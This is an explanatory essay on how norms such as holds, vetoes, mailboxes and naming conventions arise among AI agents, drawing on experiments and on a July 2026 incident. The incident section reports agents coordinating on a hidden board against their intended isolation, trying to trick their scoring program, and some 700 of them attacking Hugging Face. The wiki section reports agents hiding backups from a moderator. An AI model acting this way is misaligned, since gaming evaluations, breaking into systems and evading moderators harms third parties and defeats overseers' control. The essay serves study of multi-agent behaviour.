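These figures are all best cases. If the three objectors always check at the same moment, they are no better than one, and they check during a five-minute wait only half the time. Three objectors are also no better than one if only B knows about the monthly report. If the checks come at random moments, ten minutes apart on average, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−kw/T). At least one objector then checks during a five-minute wait 78% of the time, and even with a ten-minute wait, nobody checks in 5% of cases.

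An objector must also recognise the problem after reading the announcement. If each one does so only 70% of the time, the chance of an objection during a five-minute wait falls from 87.5% to 72.5%. Objecting also takes time. If an agent needs half a minute to generate and post its reply, it must read the announcement in the first half of a one-minute wait to object in time, and the chance of an objection falls from 27.1% to 14.3%.

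Agents may not check the board as regularly as the formula assumes. Carlini found that Claude can't tell the time and, if left alone, will spend hours running tests. An instruction to check every ten minutes may therefore have little effect, and A can't reliably judge when five minutes have passed. The control programs should do the timing and the checking. They could also confirm that each objector's model has processed the announcement, so that silence at least means the agent has seen it. Confirming delivery isn't enough, because Claude Code, for example, reports a message as sent once it has written it to the recipient's mailbox file, which may be well before the recipient's model processes it.

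A short wait may be enough if A can easily undo the change, but before A deletes the only copy of a database, it would be better to require explicit approval from someone who knows what the database is for.

### Does a group listen to the one agent that knows?

A right to object helps only if the agent with the decisive information realises that it matters and says so. If the decision goes to a vote, the other agents also have to believe what it says. Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" tasks, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. In these tasks, the facts everyone has favour the wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by adding facts that individual members hold. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of such studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, in which groups of people spent much more time on shared facts than on unshared ones, and chose correctly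 significantly less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four Claude agents, who had to choose between two options, for example when hiring someone or buying a property. After a discussion, each agent voted, and Anthropic counted the group as correct if the better option got a majority. It ran 400 episodes for each model. For comparison, a single agent received all the facts and made the decision.

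Single agents were right nearly 100% of the time. Groups running Mythos 5 were right in about 85% of episodes, and groups running the other models in only 17–36%. With 400 episodes per model, such a large gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Discussion left most of these groups worse off than if they had ignored the facts and tossed a coin, which would have been right half the time.

The single-agent comparison shows that the models could solve the tasks, so the problem was in how the groups shared and used information. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses the same comparison for this reason. But Anthropic's scores don't distinguish agents that never mentioned their facts from those that did and were ignored. A veto would help only in the second case, because it lets an agent stop a decision without first persuading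 the others. An agent that keeps quiet because it doesn't see why its fact matters won't use a veto either. Requiring every agent to list what it knows before the group discusses the options might help more.

Making agents more willing to trust a lone dissenter would also make them easier to mislead. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, though it could have noticed that the liar's reports contradicted the others'. Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time when the scout lied more often, but the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Agents that believed everyone more readily would do better in the hidden-profile groups and worse with the lying scout. Anthropic therefore argues that trust has to depend on the circumstances, just as a court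 protects a lone witness but discounts testimony from someone with an interest in the case. A veto rule could apply this idea by requiring an objector to give a reason that others can check. In the database example, B could point to the line in its report program that reads customers_2019.

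## Which rules have AI agents invented for themselves?

The agents on the July 2026 message board took about five days to work out rules among themselves, such as who could object to a plan and how long to wait for an answer. No designer had set these rules for them. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, could read both the agents' messages and the reasoning that preceded them, which makes this case the fullest record yet of rules that agents have made up while working.

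The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into a program through a particular vulnerability. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and intended each to work alone. Many had impossible tasks because the vulnerability they were assigned couldn't get them into the program. Some of these agents found a board where they could leave text for others, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and July 13. They worked together mostly on ways to trick the program that they expected to score them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, largely in the hope of learning how the scoring worked. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an unreleased OpenAI research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators had the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts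 of agents' actions and reasoning.

### Names and labels

Each message on the board was a single short line of text with no separate fields for the sender, recipient or subject, so agents had to fit these into the line itself. They started doing so on the first evening. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The first message asked for help and began with zzHELP. The tool agents used to read the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so anything that began with zz appeared above millions of unrelated entries. METR suggests that the agent that wrote the message may have got the idea from a name it had just seen, zzhacked. The other agents adopted the prefix, and METR and an OpenAI researcher found nothing that looked like a message among the entries without it. An agent could have put its messages above everyone else's by starting them with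 zzz, but none of the messages METR reproduces starts that way.

After the prefix, most messages followed a similar pattern. Here are the parts of a note that one agent posted on July 9:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| zz | Puts the message near the top of the list |
| NOTE | Gives the type of message |
| AIC71C | Names the sender |
| TO66040 | Names the recipient |
| OS2113 | Apparently gives the time, since the agent posted the note at 21:13 UTC |
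| The rest of the line | Announces a mailbox and asks the recipient to post a result there |

Other common types were ASK, ANSWER, OFFER, IDEA and URG, for urgent messages. Questions often ended with the label that the answer should carry. An agent called 9180, for example, asked for replies under zzANSWER9180, so it could find them by searching for that string. This label identifies the agent that asked but not the question, so an agent with two open questions can't use it to tell which one a reply answers. Some agents solved this by adding a number or a subject to the label.

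The founder called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. Many handles contained a task number, which helped agents with the same task find one another, and a letter at the end could tell those agents apart. A new agent that shared the founder's task deliberately chose a handle that would distinguish it from the founder, which is a simple way to break the symmetry between copies of one model. METR traced messages to the agents that wrote them and found that a handle usually belonged to one agent throughout. Nothing enforced this, and after a case of mistaken identity on July 13, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically.

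METR also sorted the messages by type. Leaving out files, the counts for the week up to July 13 were:

| Type | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The coordination messages include holds, vetoes, claims, assignments, plans and go-aheads, and METR gives no separate figure for any of them. The sorting also depended on how a message began, so AIC71C's note, which begins with NOTE, would count as information even though it ends with "HOLD_ours". The 5% is therefore a poor guide to how often agents asked one another to wait.

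### Files in pieces

On the morning of July 9, agents also began to share programs and notes that were much too long for one message. They encoded each file as text, cut the text into pieces and posted each piece as a separate entry. The 5,161 files that METR identified up to July 13 took up 972,978 entries, or about 190 per file.

The reader of such a file has to put the pieces in order and know whether any are missing. Agents numbered the pieces to show their order, and some also gave the total, as in "12 of 40". Without a total, a reader can't tell a complete file from one whose last pieces haven't arrived.

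The agents never settled on a single format. METR found a wide variety of numbering schemes, and many agents had their own scripts for sending and importing files. Agents may have felt little pressure to agree because a language model can inspect the pieces of a file and write a script to join them, whereas a conventional program would reject an unfamiliar format. The variety may still have made files harder to recover. METR could decode 4,489 (77%) of the 5,855 files it identified on the whole board. Some of the others were incomplete or corrupted, though METR's own reconstruction may have failed in some cases.

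METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found none that succeeded. In practice the board only grew, so agents could post to it without locks. The agents' machines were sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased an agent's most recent memories but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages that it did not remember sending. Some agents began to post backups of their notes because of the resets. An agent that has forgotten a promise can also find it again if the promise is on the board.

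### The invention of the mailbox

By the evening of July 9, the main list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes. At roughly four characters per token, that is more than three million tokens, far too many to read for one reply. At 21:13, AIC71C created an entry called zzMAILBOX_AIC71C_RESET, where other agents could put messages as if in a folder. The agent announced the mailbox in the note above, citing the length of the main list, but no agent ever posted there.

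About five hours later, an agent called 23619E had the same trouble with the main list and, METR believes, independently found the same solution. OpenAI let METR quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, so this agent's reasoning is available only in paraphrase. The agent notes that a mailbox would depart from the existing convention and considers introducing a new one. It created zzINBOX23619E and posted a public instruction on how to leave replies there.

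A few minutes later, 23619E tried to answer 23619B, which METR believes had the same task, through an inbox called zzINBOX23619B. The inbox didn't exist, so 23619E posted on the main list as usual. About five hours later, 23619B sent a message to 23619E's inbox. By July 11, that inbox contained 12 entries, including messages from 23619B and a third agent, 23619F, and 23619E's own status reports. By then 23619B also had an inbox, and 23619E had left messages in it.

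The first clear case of copying came from outside this group. About eight hours after 23619E created its inbox, an inbox called zzINBOX_H3BLOSC appeared. Seven minutes later, another agent looked into it and reasoned, again in METR's paraphrase, that it would use the new convention because its own inbox might be much shorter than the main list. The agent created zzINBOX_CURR25167X and tested it with a message. That inbox eventually held 124 entries.

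It isn't clear why the first mailbox failed. AIC71C addressed its note to one agent and asked for one result "if convenient", while 23619E gave instructions to everyone and had a partner with a good reason to write to it. These differences may explain the failure, but with only two cases, it may also have been luck.

Similar behaviour alone is weak evidence that one agent copied another, because copies of one model with the same problem may well find the same solution without any contact, as Anthropic's agents did with their branch names. METR could identify the later case as copying only because it could read the agent's reasoning. METR couldn't tell whether H3BLOSC had copied 23619E or had invented the inbox again.

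There is better evidence that inboxes became a convention in Lewis's sense, at least among a few agents. 23619E used the main list when it found that 23619B had no inbox, then switched to the inbox once 23619B had one. Its behaviour depended on what the other agent did, so using inboxes was more than a shared habit. METR counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by July 13, though it doesn't say how many agents sent them.

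### Owners, holds and vetoes

Agents called one another "owners" of projects and resources. The agent that shared the founder's task had a much larger budget and became the main organiser of the early work. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received an assignment that traced back to it. It assigned work without taking bids, made individual agents the owners of projects and told some of them to recruit helpers. In one message it claimed some jobs for itself, suggested others for the recipient and asked the recipient to avoid duplicate work.

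Ownership of a resource meant that other agents weren't supposed to change it. METR describes a team that kept a file in a shared store, which only its owner, an agent the team called B, was supposed to write. The file disappeared, and B seemed unresponsive. Another member, D, had a copy and tested it. It then asked itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" D remembered that a third member, C, had once waited and then put an approved file in place as an emergency measure. D decided to do the same and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so D uploaded its copy. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and promised to hold off on its own writes.

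D treated B's right as binding but not permanent. It hesitated to replace a missing file even though it had a good copy, but it couldn't know whether B had crashed, and it eventually treated B's ownership rather like an expired lease. This worked because B cooperated. B could have returned a little later and uploaded its own file without reading the board, and there was no fencing token to stop it. METR doesn't say how long D waited, so we can't judge whether the countdown gave B a fair chance to answer. The reference to C is perhaps the most interesting detail, because it means the team had begun to treat an earlier exception as a rule.

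In another case, an agent posted a higher-stakes proposal and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it. It waited about 40 seconds, received no veto, and proceeded. If three possible objectors each checked the board every ten minutes, at independent times, the chance that at least one could object in time was about 19%, or 5% if writing a reply took half a minute. We don't know how often these agents checked, but METR considers the lack of an answer predictable. The rule is meant to let others stop a mistake. The agent followed the form of the rule by announcing its plan and noting the lack of a veto, but the short wait gave others almost no chance to object.

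A hold failed more openly when an agent found that someone had overwritten a shared repository despite its order to leave it alone. A job due to run from that repository would now run the wrong thing. In METR's paraphrase, the agent blamed someone "reckless or malign" and decided to restore the right version quickly and post a veto. The blame suggests that the agent saw the hold as a norm. But we don't know whether the other agent had read the hold. It may have planned its change before the hold appeared, as agent B could in the utils.py example. The veto had the same weakness as the hold, because another agent could ignore or overlook it. A repository that rejected changes based on an old version would have caught an accidental overwrite without anyone having to read the board.

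In the clearest case of compliance, an agent that had gained the ability to send emails considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It asked itself, "Is that appropriate?" and worried that the email might count as social engineering, which means getting access by manipulating people. So it posted a request for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email because it would probably be unwanted and would be social engineering. The first agent accepted the veto at once and did not send the email.

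This procedure was much better than the 40-second window. The agent asked for an answer instead of relying on silence, the objector gave its reason, and one objection was enough. But the agent already had doubts, so it gave up little by obeying the veto. A harder test would be a veto on something the agent badly wanted to do. The objection was also narrow. The objector's handle, 38148C, matches, apart from one capital letter, the handle of the agent whose discoveries had started the attack on Hugging Face. It seems to have objected to deceiving a person while it took part in breaking into a company.

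Agents could also react to silence by stopping. One agent announced a risky test on its own machine and promised to report the result, but it never did. Over the next ten minutes the others grew worried and eventually told everyone not to repeat the test. METR found that agents were much more careful about such tests afterwards. These agents had treated silence as a sign of failure, whereas D and the agent with the 40-second window treated it as consent. Either reading can be reasonable, depending on whether a working agent would have had the time and a reason to speak.

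Later, an agent called NEWSIG made this kind of silence easier to interpret by setting up a program that posted to the board at regular intervals, so the others could see when its machine had been reset. Engineers call such a signal a heartbeat. If B had run one, D would have had a better idea of whether to wait.

These cases support METR's cautious judgement that the rules varied in effectiveness but that agents often followed them in reasonable ways, though they don't show how often. Many agents broke some holds, including the one that a lone agent kept to. METR also notes that agents talked and reasoned as if they were highly coordinated, with teams, deadlines and phases. This language doesn't establish that they were, and a few agents whose reasoning mentions "owners" may not be representative of all 1,200.

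### How far to trust the account

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they expect errors remain. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

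Bias is a bigger worry than random error for the study of norms. The analysis agents chose most of the anecdotes, and METR found that they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR warns that the analysis agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents they read about were. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it deliberately misled the investigators, though they noticed no case of this.

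The four cases of ownership, holds and vetoes come from this selection. METR also searched all the transcripts for team structures and coordination, but the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of what they found. Someone who worked through that material could find out how often agents obeyed a hold, how long veto windows lasted and whether agents that broke the rules had read them. Until then, the cases are good evidence that such behaviour occurs, but not of how typical it was.

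The records are fairly complete. METR traced 99 of 100 randomly sampled messages to the agent that wrote them or to a script that the agent had probably written. It estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The times of agents' actions are reconstructions, usually accurate to within a minute but occasionally wrong by hours. These errors matter for claims about who invented something first, though less so for the mailboxes, because the board's own entries carried timestamps.

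### Were the rules spontaneous?

In one sense, the agents plainly invented these rules. OpenAI had meant them to be isolated, so nobody had given them a protocol for the board. The founder began using entries for messages several hours after discovering that it could create them, and in its reasoning it treated this as a new idea, so it wasn't simply carrying out a habit.

But the agents may have been inclined to cooperate before they used the board. One researcher whom METR cites said agents had been trained to collaborate with others in certain cases. METR didn't investigate which cases or how many agents this affected. Such training might explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers so readily, but it wouldn't by itself explain why they put zz in front of their messages.

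The July board also wasn't the first. Several researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up improvised boards since at least May 2026, and OpenAI has described such boards in training. OpenAI erased one on July 6, two days before the agents founded the new one, so they couldn't have learned the new board's rules by reading the old one. Training may instead have reinforced the habits behind those rules, if agents used boards while a model was in training and did better on their tasks as a result. METR couldn't test this because its investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

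"Single writer", "owner", "hold", "inbox" and "ACK" (for acknowledgement) are also ordinary terms among engineers, and numbered pieces and heartbeats are standard methods. The models' training data included thousands of descriptions of them. When 23619E came up with an inbox, it probably recalled a familiar device and recognised that the board needed one. "Invention" is a generous word for this, although we also use it when people do much the same.

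The agents' own contribution was to choose devices that suited a board with one long list, short entries and no fields, and to adapt them when they didn't work. The zz prefix came from the sorting order of one particular tool, so it is hard to see how they could have copied it whole from a textbook. METR also noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context. METR suggests they may have shared implicit context because they were instances of the same or similar models with similar tasks. That shared context would make new conventions easy to introduce, but a group of quite different models might not have it.

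Researchers could separate recall from invention by putting agents on a board where the familiar devices fail, such as one that scrambles the order of entries and limits each agent to one message an hour. If agents still posted long lists of numbered pieces, this would suggest that they were repeating what they had read. If they found rules that suited the new limits, it would be fairer to call those rules "spontaneous".

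### Agents on a public wiki

A second record became public on September 4, 2026, when independent researchers published it on the website collusion.wiki. It covers a different group of agents, which also identified themselves as OpenAI's and mostly used DSEWiki, an almost abandoned German wiki for programmers. The researchers believe that this group was distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The two records complement each other:

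| | July message board | Public wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | July 8–13 | May 24 to July 2, mostly June 16–22 |
| Size | About 1,200 agents | More than 3,700 self-given names |
| Messages | More than 70,000, including files | About 18,000 |
| Task | Break into a program | Look up figures on the web |
| Who can read the messages | OpenAI and the investigators | Anyone |
| Who can read the reasoning | OpenAI and the investigators | OpenAI only |

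Each wiki agent usually had to answer five questions in a row. It had plenty of time for the first, over 15 minutes in one example, and then a long break. It had to answer the later questions very quickly, in 65 seconds for instance, and didn't know in advance what they would be. Many agents got the same questions as earlier agents, so an agent that posted its questions and answers could save a later one a lot of time. At first the agents only posted lists of useful links. On June 16 they began to write to one another in large numbers, and they made about 13,000 edits in a week.

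Some of the wiki agents' habits resemble those on the July board. They chose names that set them apart, such as OpenAIJul3Watcher and OAIResearchMar26. The words in each name referred to the agent's task, and the dates differed because each agent had apparently been given a different, random current date. Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website, found ways to bypass restrictions* reports that about half of the names suggested a connection with OpenAI. Several handles on the July board, such as APR25 and DAVJUL7, also look like dates, though METR doesn't explain them. The wiki agents also split large files and stored part of an education dataset on pages numbered Map0 to Map3.

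The most striking resemblance is that both groups started names with the letter Z. They used alphabetical order to solve different problems, so it is probably misleading to infer that one group learned the prefix from the other. On the July board, zz brought a message to the top of the list. A prefix had no such effect on the wiki because, as *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) points out, its only general list showed the newest edits first. There, a human moderator had started to delete the agents' pages, and according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents noticed on June 19 that the deletions went in alphabetical order. They made backup copies whose names began with ZZZ, which the moderator would reach last, and one agent posted a notice on where to look if its page disappeared.

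Sharing answers also requires less coordination than sharing a file or a server. An agent that posts a figure for tobacco use in 1990 doesn't need other agents to wait, and a second agent that posts the same figure does no harm. We should therefore expect fewer holds and owners on a board for sharing answers, even if its agents are equally capable of inventing them.

Several outside analyses have followed. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* attributes the agents' collective behavior to copying, based on the complete record minus some agents that only posted links. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) is another reconstruction from public data. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (October 2026) borrows a distinction from research on human wikis, where editors coordinate explicitly when they communicate directly and implicitly when a few of them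 do most of the work. By this standard, the agents were coordinating explicitly by June 16. The analysis contrasts them with pricing programs in earlier experiments, which learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

All this work is done without access to the agents' reasoning, so it can show which agent used a phrase first and which used it next, but not whether the later agent had read the earlier use. METR's mailbox story shows how easily two agents can arrive at the same idea separately. Page views could help a little, because they show what agents' tools fetched before an agent wrote.

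More such records may exist. METR mentions reports of improvised boards among other companies' agents. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds are only a handful of posts, many lack independent confirmation, and OpenAI has acknowledged only the German wiki. Volunteers can search only public sites, so they would not have found the July board, which was inside OpenAI's own systems.

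## How does a convention arise and spread through a population of agents?

Agents on the July board started using mailboxes one after another, but a few cases from a single week aren't enough to explain why one habit spreads and another dies out. Researchers study this with small games that they can run dozens of times, changing one thing at a time.

### Why a small lead grows

Suppose two agents each name a letter, Q or M, without knowing what the other will name. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The payoffs (A's first, then B's) are:

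| | B names Q | B names M |
|---|---|---|
| A names Q | 100, 100 | −50, −50 |
| A names M | −50, −50 | 100, 100 |

As with the labels Q_ and ASK_, there are two equilibria, one for each letter, and nothing in the payoffs favours either.

Now suppose each agent meets a random member of a large population every time. If a share x of the population names M, an agent that names M earns 150x − 50 points on average, and one that names Q earns 100 − 150x. M is therefore the better choice when more than half of the population names it.

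An agent can't see the whole population, only its own recent partners. Suppose it names whichever letter most of its last five partners named. The chance that at least three of the five named M is

F(x) = 10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵.

If 60% of the population names M, F(x) is 68%, so about 68% will name M next. Applying the formula repeatedly gives 81%, then 95%, then 99.9%. An exact tie would last forever under this formula, but 24 agents choosing at random split 12 to 12 only 16% of the time.

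Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a rule that requires even less information, called "highest cumulative reward", in *On the Emergence of Social Conventions* (1997). An agent adds up the points it has recently earned from each option and switches if the other option has the higher total. Suppose a match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50. An agent that has named Q four times and matched once has a total of −50 for Q. If it has also named M once and matched, its total for M is 100, so it switches to M. The agent needs to know only its own choices and points. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that a population following this rule in a simple coordination game eventually settles on one convention, so very simple programs can establish one without language or any concept of a group.

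### The naming game

In the game above, the designer supplies the two options. In the naming game, agents can invent them. The standard version works as follows:

1. Every agent starts with an empty list of names for the same object.
2. Two random agents meet, one as speaker and one as hearer.
3. The speaker picks a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
4. If the hearer has that name on its list, both agents delete all their other names.
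5. If not, the hearer adds the name to its list.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat with another pair. Suppose A invents "blip" and says it to B, and C invents "dax" and says it to B. B now has both names. If B next says "blip" to A, both keep only "blip", which leaves "dax" only on C's list. The number of names grows at first, then falls as successful meetings remove the alternatives. Once every agent has the same single name, the rules give no way to change it.

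According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the number of meetings needed to reach consensus grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of agents. Ten times as many agents need about 32 times as many meetings, or about three times as many per agent. In the same paper, a language model acting as the hearer decides whether it knows a name, which allows two mistakes that the standard rules exclude. The model may reject a name that is on its list, or accept one that isn't and replace its whole list with that name.

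### Conventions among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers randomly paired agents within populations of 24, all running the same model. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters, with the payoffs in the table above. Its prompt contained the rules and a record of its last five interactions. The researchers told each agent that it was playing with one other player and didn't mention a population, so it had a reason to match its partner but none to seek general agreement.

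Every population settled on one letter. Three of the four models did so by population round 15, and the oldest, Llama 2 70B, took longer. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), which uses a similar set-up, defines a round as N pairwise interactions in a population of N agents. If Ashery and colleagues counted the same way, 15 rounds were 360 interactions, with each agent taking part in 30 on average. Populations of up to 200 agents needed a similar number of rounds.

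Some letters won much more often than others, partly because agents preferred them from the start. Given the whole alphabet, agents running Llama 3 strongly preferred A initially, and their populations always ended on A. But a preference also appeared between Q and M, even though agents with no memory chose them about equally often. The researchers then tested how many committed agents, which always name the other letter, were needed to overturn each convention.

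| Model | First choices that were M | Runs that ended on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

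The bias is clear for the three Llama models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it may be chance, since 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The bias also depended on the letters. With F and J, Llama 3 populations ended on F in 24 of 40 runs, which could easily happen by chance.

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to agents' third interaction. After its first interaction, an agent almost always repeated a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, much as Shoham and Tennenholtz's rule prescribes. In the third interaction, however, 56% of choices were M. An agent that first named M while its partner named Q, and then named Q while its partner named M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Each agent's slight preference then spread because agents learned from one another's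 choices.

The paper describes this as a collective bias that arises although single agents have none, but single agents are unbiased only when their memory is empty. The 85% and 45% figures come from single agents given particular memories, so a developer could in principle find the bias by testing one agent on many possible histories, without running a population.

### How many agents can overturn a convention?

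The rule of following most of one's last five partners explains why there is a threshold at all. Suppose a population has settled on M, and a share c of its members now always names Q. If a share q of the others also names Q, an agent's next partner names Q with probability c + (1 − c)q. The share of the others that will name Q next is therefore

F(c + (1 − c)q).

Suppose q starts at 0. If 10% of the agents are committed, q rises to about 1% and stays there, because an ordinary agent seldom meets three committed agents in five interactions. If 20% are committed, each convert makes the next more likely, and q rises until everyone names Q. In a large population, the threshold between these two outcomes is about 16.5% committed.

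In an experiment that Ashery and colleagues cite, human groups needed a committed minority of about 25% to overturn a convention. Claude's threshold of 21% is close to that and to the simple rule, but the Llama thresholds range from 0%, where Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q for M without any committed agents, to 67%, which is a majority. The strength of the existing convention mattered at least as much as the number of agents committed to replacing it.

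These figures aren't fully comparable. The Llama 3 test used twice as many agents, a memory of three interactions instead of five, and only three runs. For the other models, the researchers counted a convention as overturned only if it changed within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

### A convention or a shared habit?

Barrie and Törnberg objected in 2025 that these results could come from the models' training data, since a model might recognise the game and reproduce its known ending. They also argued that agreement is trivial if agents keep using whichever name last matched. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that agreement within pairs doesn't produce agreement across a population, because different pairs would stick to different names if every agent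 kept its first successful one. They also asked several models about the game, and every answer described two players, so the models had apparently not recognised an experiment about populations.

Their best evidence is that a committed minority could get other agents to abandon a convention that everyone already followed. Reciting the usual ending of such games wouldn't explain that change. The models may still have learned to repeat successful choices from texts about these games, but people also learn how to coordinate from others, so a convention can be real even if the agents didn't invent the strategy they use to follow it.

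A larger test raises more doubt about how much the agents negotiate. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a naming game with 24 agents and ten names on twelve models small enough for a consumer graphics card. Conventions formed with ten of the models. Six of them reached one after 50 interactions, the earliest the test could detect it. In the five of these with complete records, both agents chose the first name in the list in every one of the first twenty interactions.

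All the agents had seen the names in the same order, so Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list. The five models then took 75 to 129 interactions but still agreed on a name. The delay suggests that the agents negotiated, but only briefly because they already favoured the same name. For comparison, the standard naming game took a median of 2,076 interactions. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, took much longer with shuffled lists and reached agreement in only two of three runs.

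When agents immediately agree on a favourite name, this looks more like a shared habit than a convention, much as people in a cold city all wear coats without copying one another. Committed minorities help to distinguish the two because they show whether agents change when others do. In seven of the models, a minority of 20–40% overturned the existing name, so those agents did respond to one another. In two others, even 40% had no lasting effect, which fits a habit better. Bin Tareaf concludes that none of the seven thresholds falls within the human range of 21–25%. That conclusion is too precise for the two thresholds listed at 20%, because a minority in a group of 24 can be four agents (17%) or five (21%), but not exactly 20%.

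Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs to reward agents for not matching, and reports that this didn't reverse the finding that conventions form. The benchmark counts this as robustness, but if agents keep matching when it loses them points, they aren't responding to the incentive that makes the situation a coordination game. For some models, small changes in wording mattered more than the change in payoffs. Phi-3 formed conventions in 90% of runs when the agent's character was described in a sentence, and in none when the same description was given as a table.

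None of these results comes from a frontier model of 2026. Newer papers can also rely on older evidence. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, for example, reuses choice probabilities taken from four existing models because querying live models at every interaction would cost too much.

### Norms that cost something

An agent loses nothing by naming M instead of Q once the others do the same. Rules that require restraint, such as not marking ordinary messages as urgent, are harder to sustain. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied restraint among agents that fish from a shared lake.

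The lake holds at most 300 fish. If R⁺ fish remain after the day's catch, the next day starts with

R⁺ + rR⁺(1 − R⁺/300).

The fish population grows fastest when the lake holds half as many fish as it can support. At that level, it gains 45 fish a day in the rich version (r = 0.6), or 4.5 for each of ten agents, and 15 a day in the harsh version (r = 0.2), or 1.5 each. An agent that catches too few fish starves, and if the group catches too many, the fish run out.

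The researchers gave agents no formula for their payoffs. Each day, an agent chose how much effort to put into fishing and could punish another agent. It then revised its personal rule, proposed a rule for everyone and voted on the proposals. The winning proposal went into every agent's prompt for the next day. Agents began with either an altruistic rule, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as taking as much as possible before others did. A run ended after 50 days, or earlier if the fish ran out or an agent starved.

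In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-day limit and lasted significantly longer than the six other models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 days, whichever rule they started with. In the examples Gupta and colleagues published, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both started with maximum effort. DeepSeek-R1's agents had agreed to reduce it to 0.6 by day 10, while GPT-4o's took until day 30. In the harsh lake, the effect of the starting rule differed significantly between models. Larger models lasted longer when they started with an altruistic rule, while smaller ones collapsed early whichever rule they started with. In pairwise comparisons, only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B differed significantly in how long they lasted.

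To find out what sustained cooperation, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about other agents' results (which they call social learning), or both. They did this for three models:

| Version | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 days |
| Social learning only | 17.6 days |
| Vote only | 27.1 days |
| Both | About 23 days (calculated from the overall average) |

They conclude that some form of coordination is necessary, but the vote accounts for nearly all the benefit. Adding social learning to the vote seems to have done harm. When a lake is running out of fish, the most successful agent may be the one that overfishes most, and others may copy it. The vote also helped GPT-4o much less than the other two models. With the vote alone, GPT-4o lasted 16.7 days, compared with 32.3 for the others.

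The agents wrote the rules, but the researchers designed the vote and showed every agent the result. Rules adopted this way are very different from a norm that spreads without a procedure. The study also didn't test whether agents restrained themselves because they expected others to, which is what Bicchieri's definition of a norm requires.

The role of punishment is less clear. When Gupta and colleagues removed it from simulations of simple programs, cooperation collapsed faster, but they didn't try this with language models. Their parameter table also lists the cost of punishing as zero, although they describe punishment as costly.

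Bin Tareaf tested a game in which four agents could each put up to 20 points a round into a shared pot. Every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each of the four, or 1.6 in all, so the group gained 0.6 points but the contributor lost 0.6. Agents could then give up one point to take three from another agent. The option to punish usually raises contributions in human groups, but here final contributions fell significantly in four of nine models. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

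The models that punished most also had the largest falls in contributions, but the falls may have provoked the punishment rather than resulted from it. Several models already contributed almost everything without punishment, so punishment could do little to raise their contributions. Still, the results give designers a reason not to assume that letting agents penalise one another will strengthen a norm.

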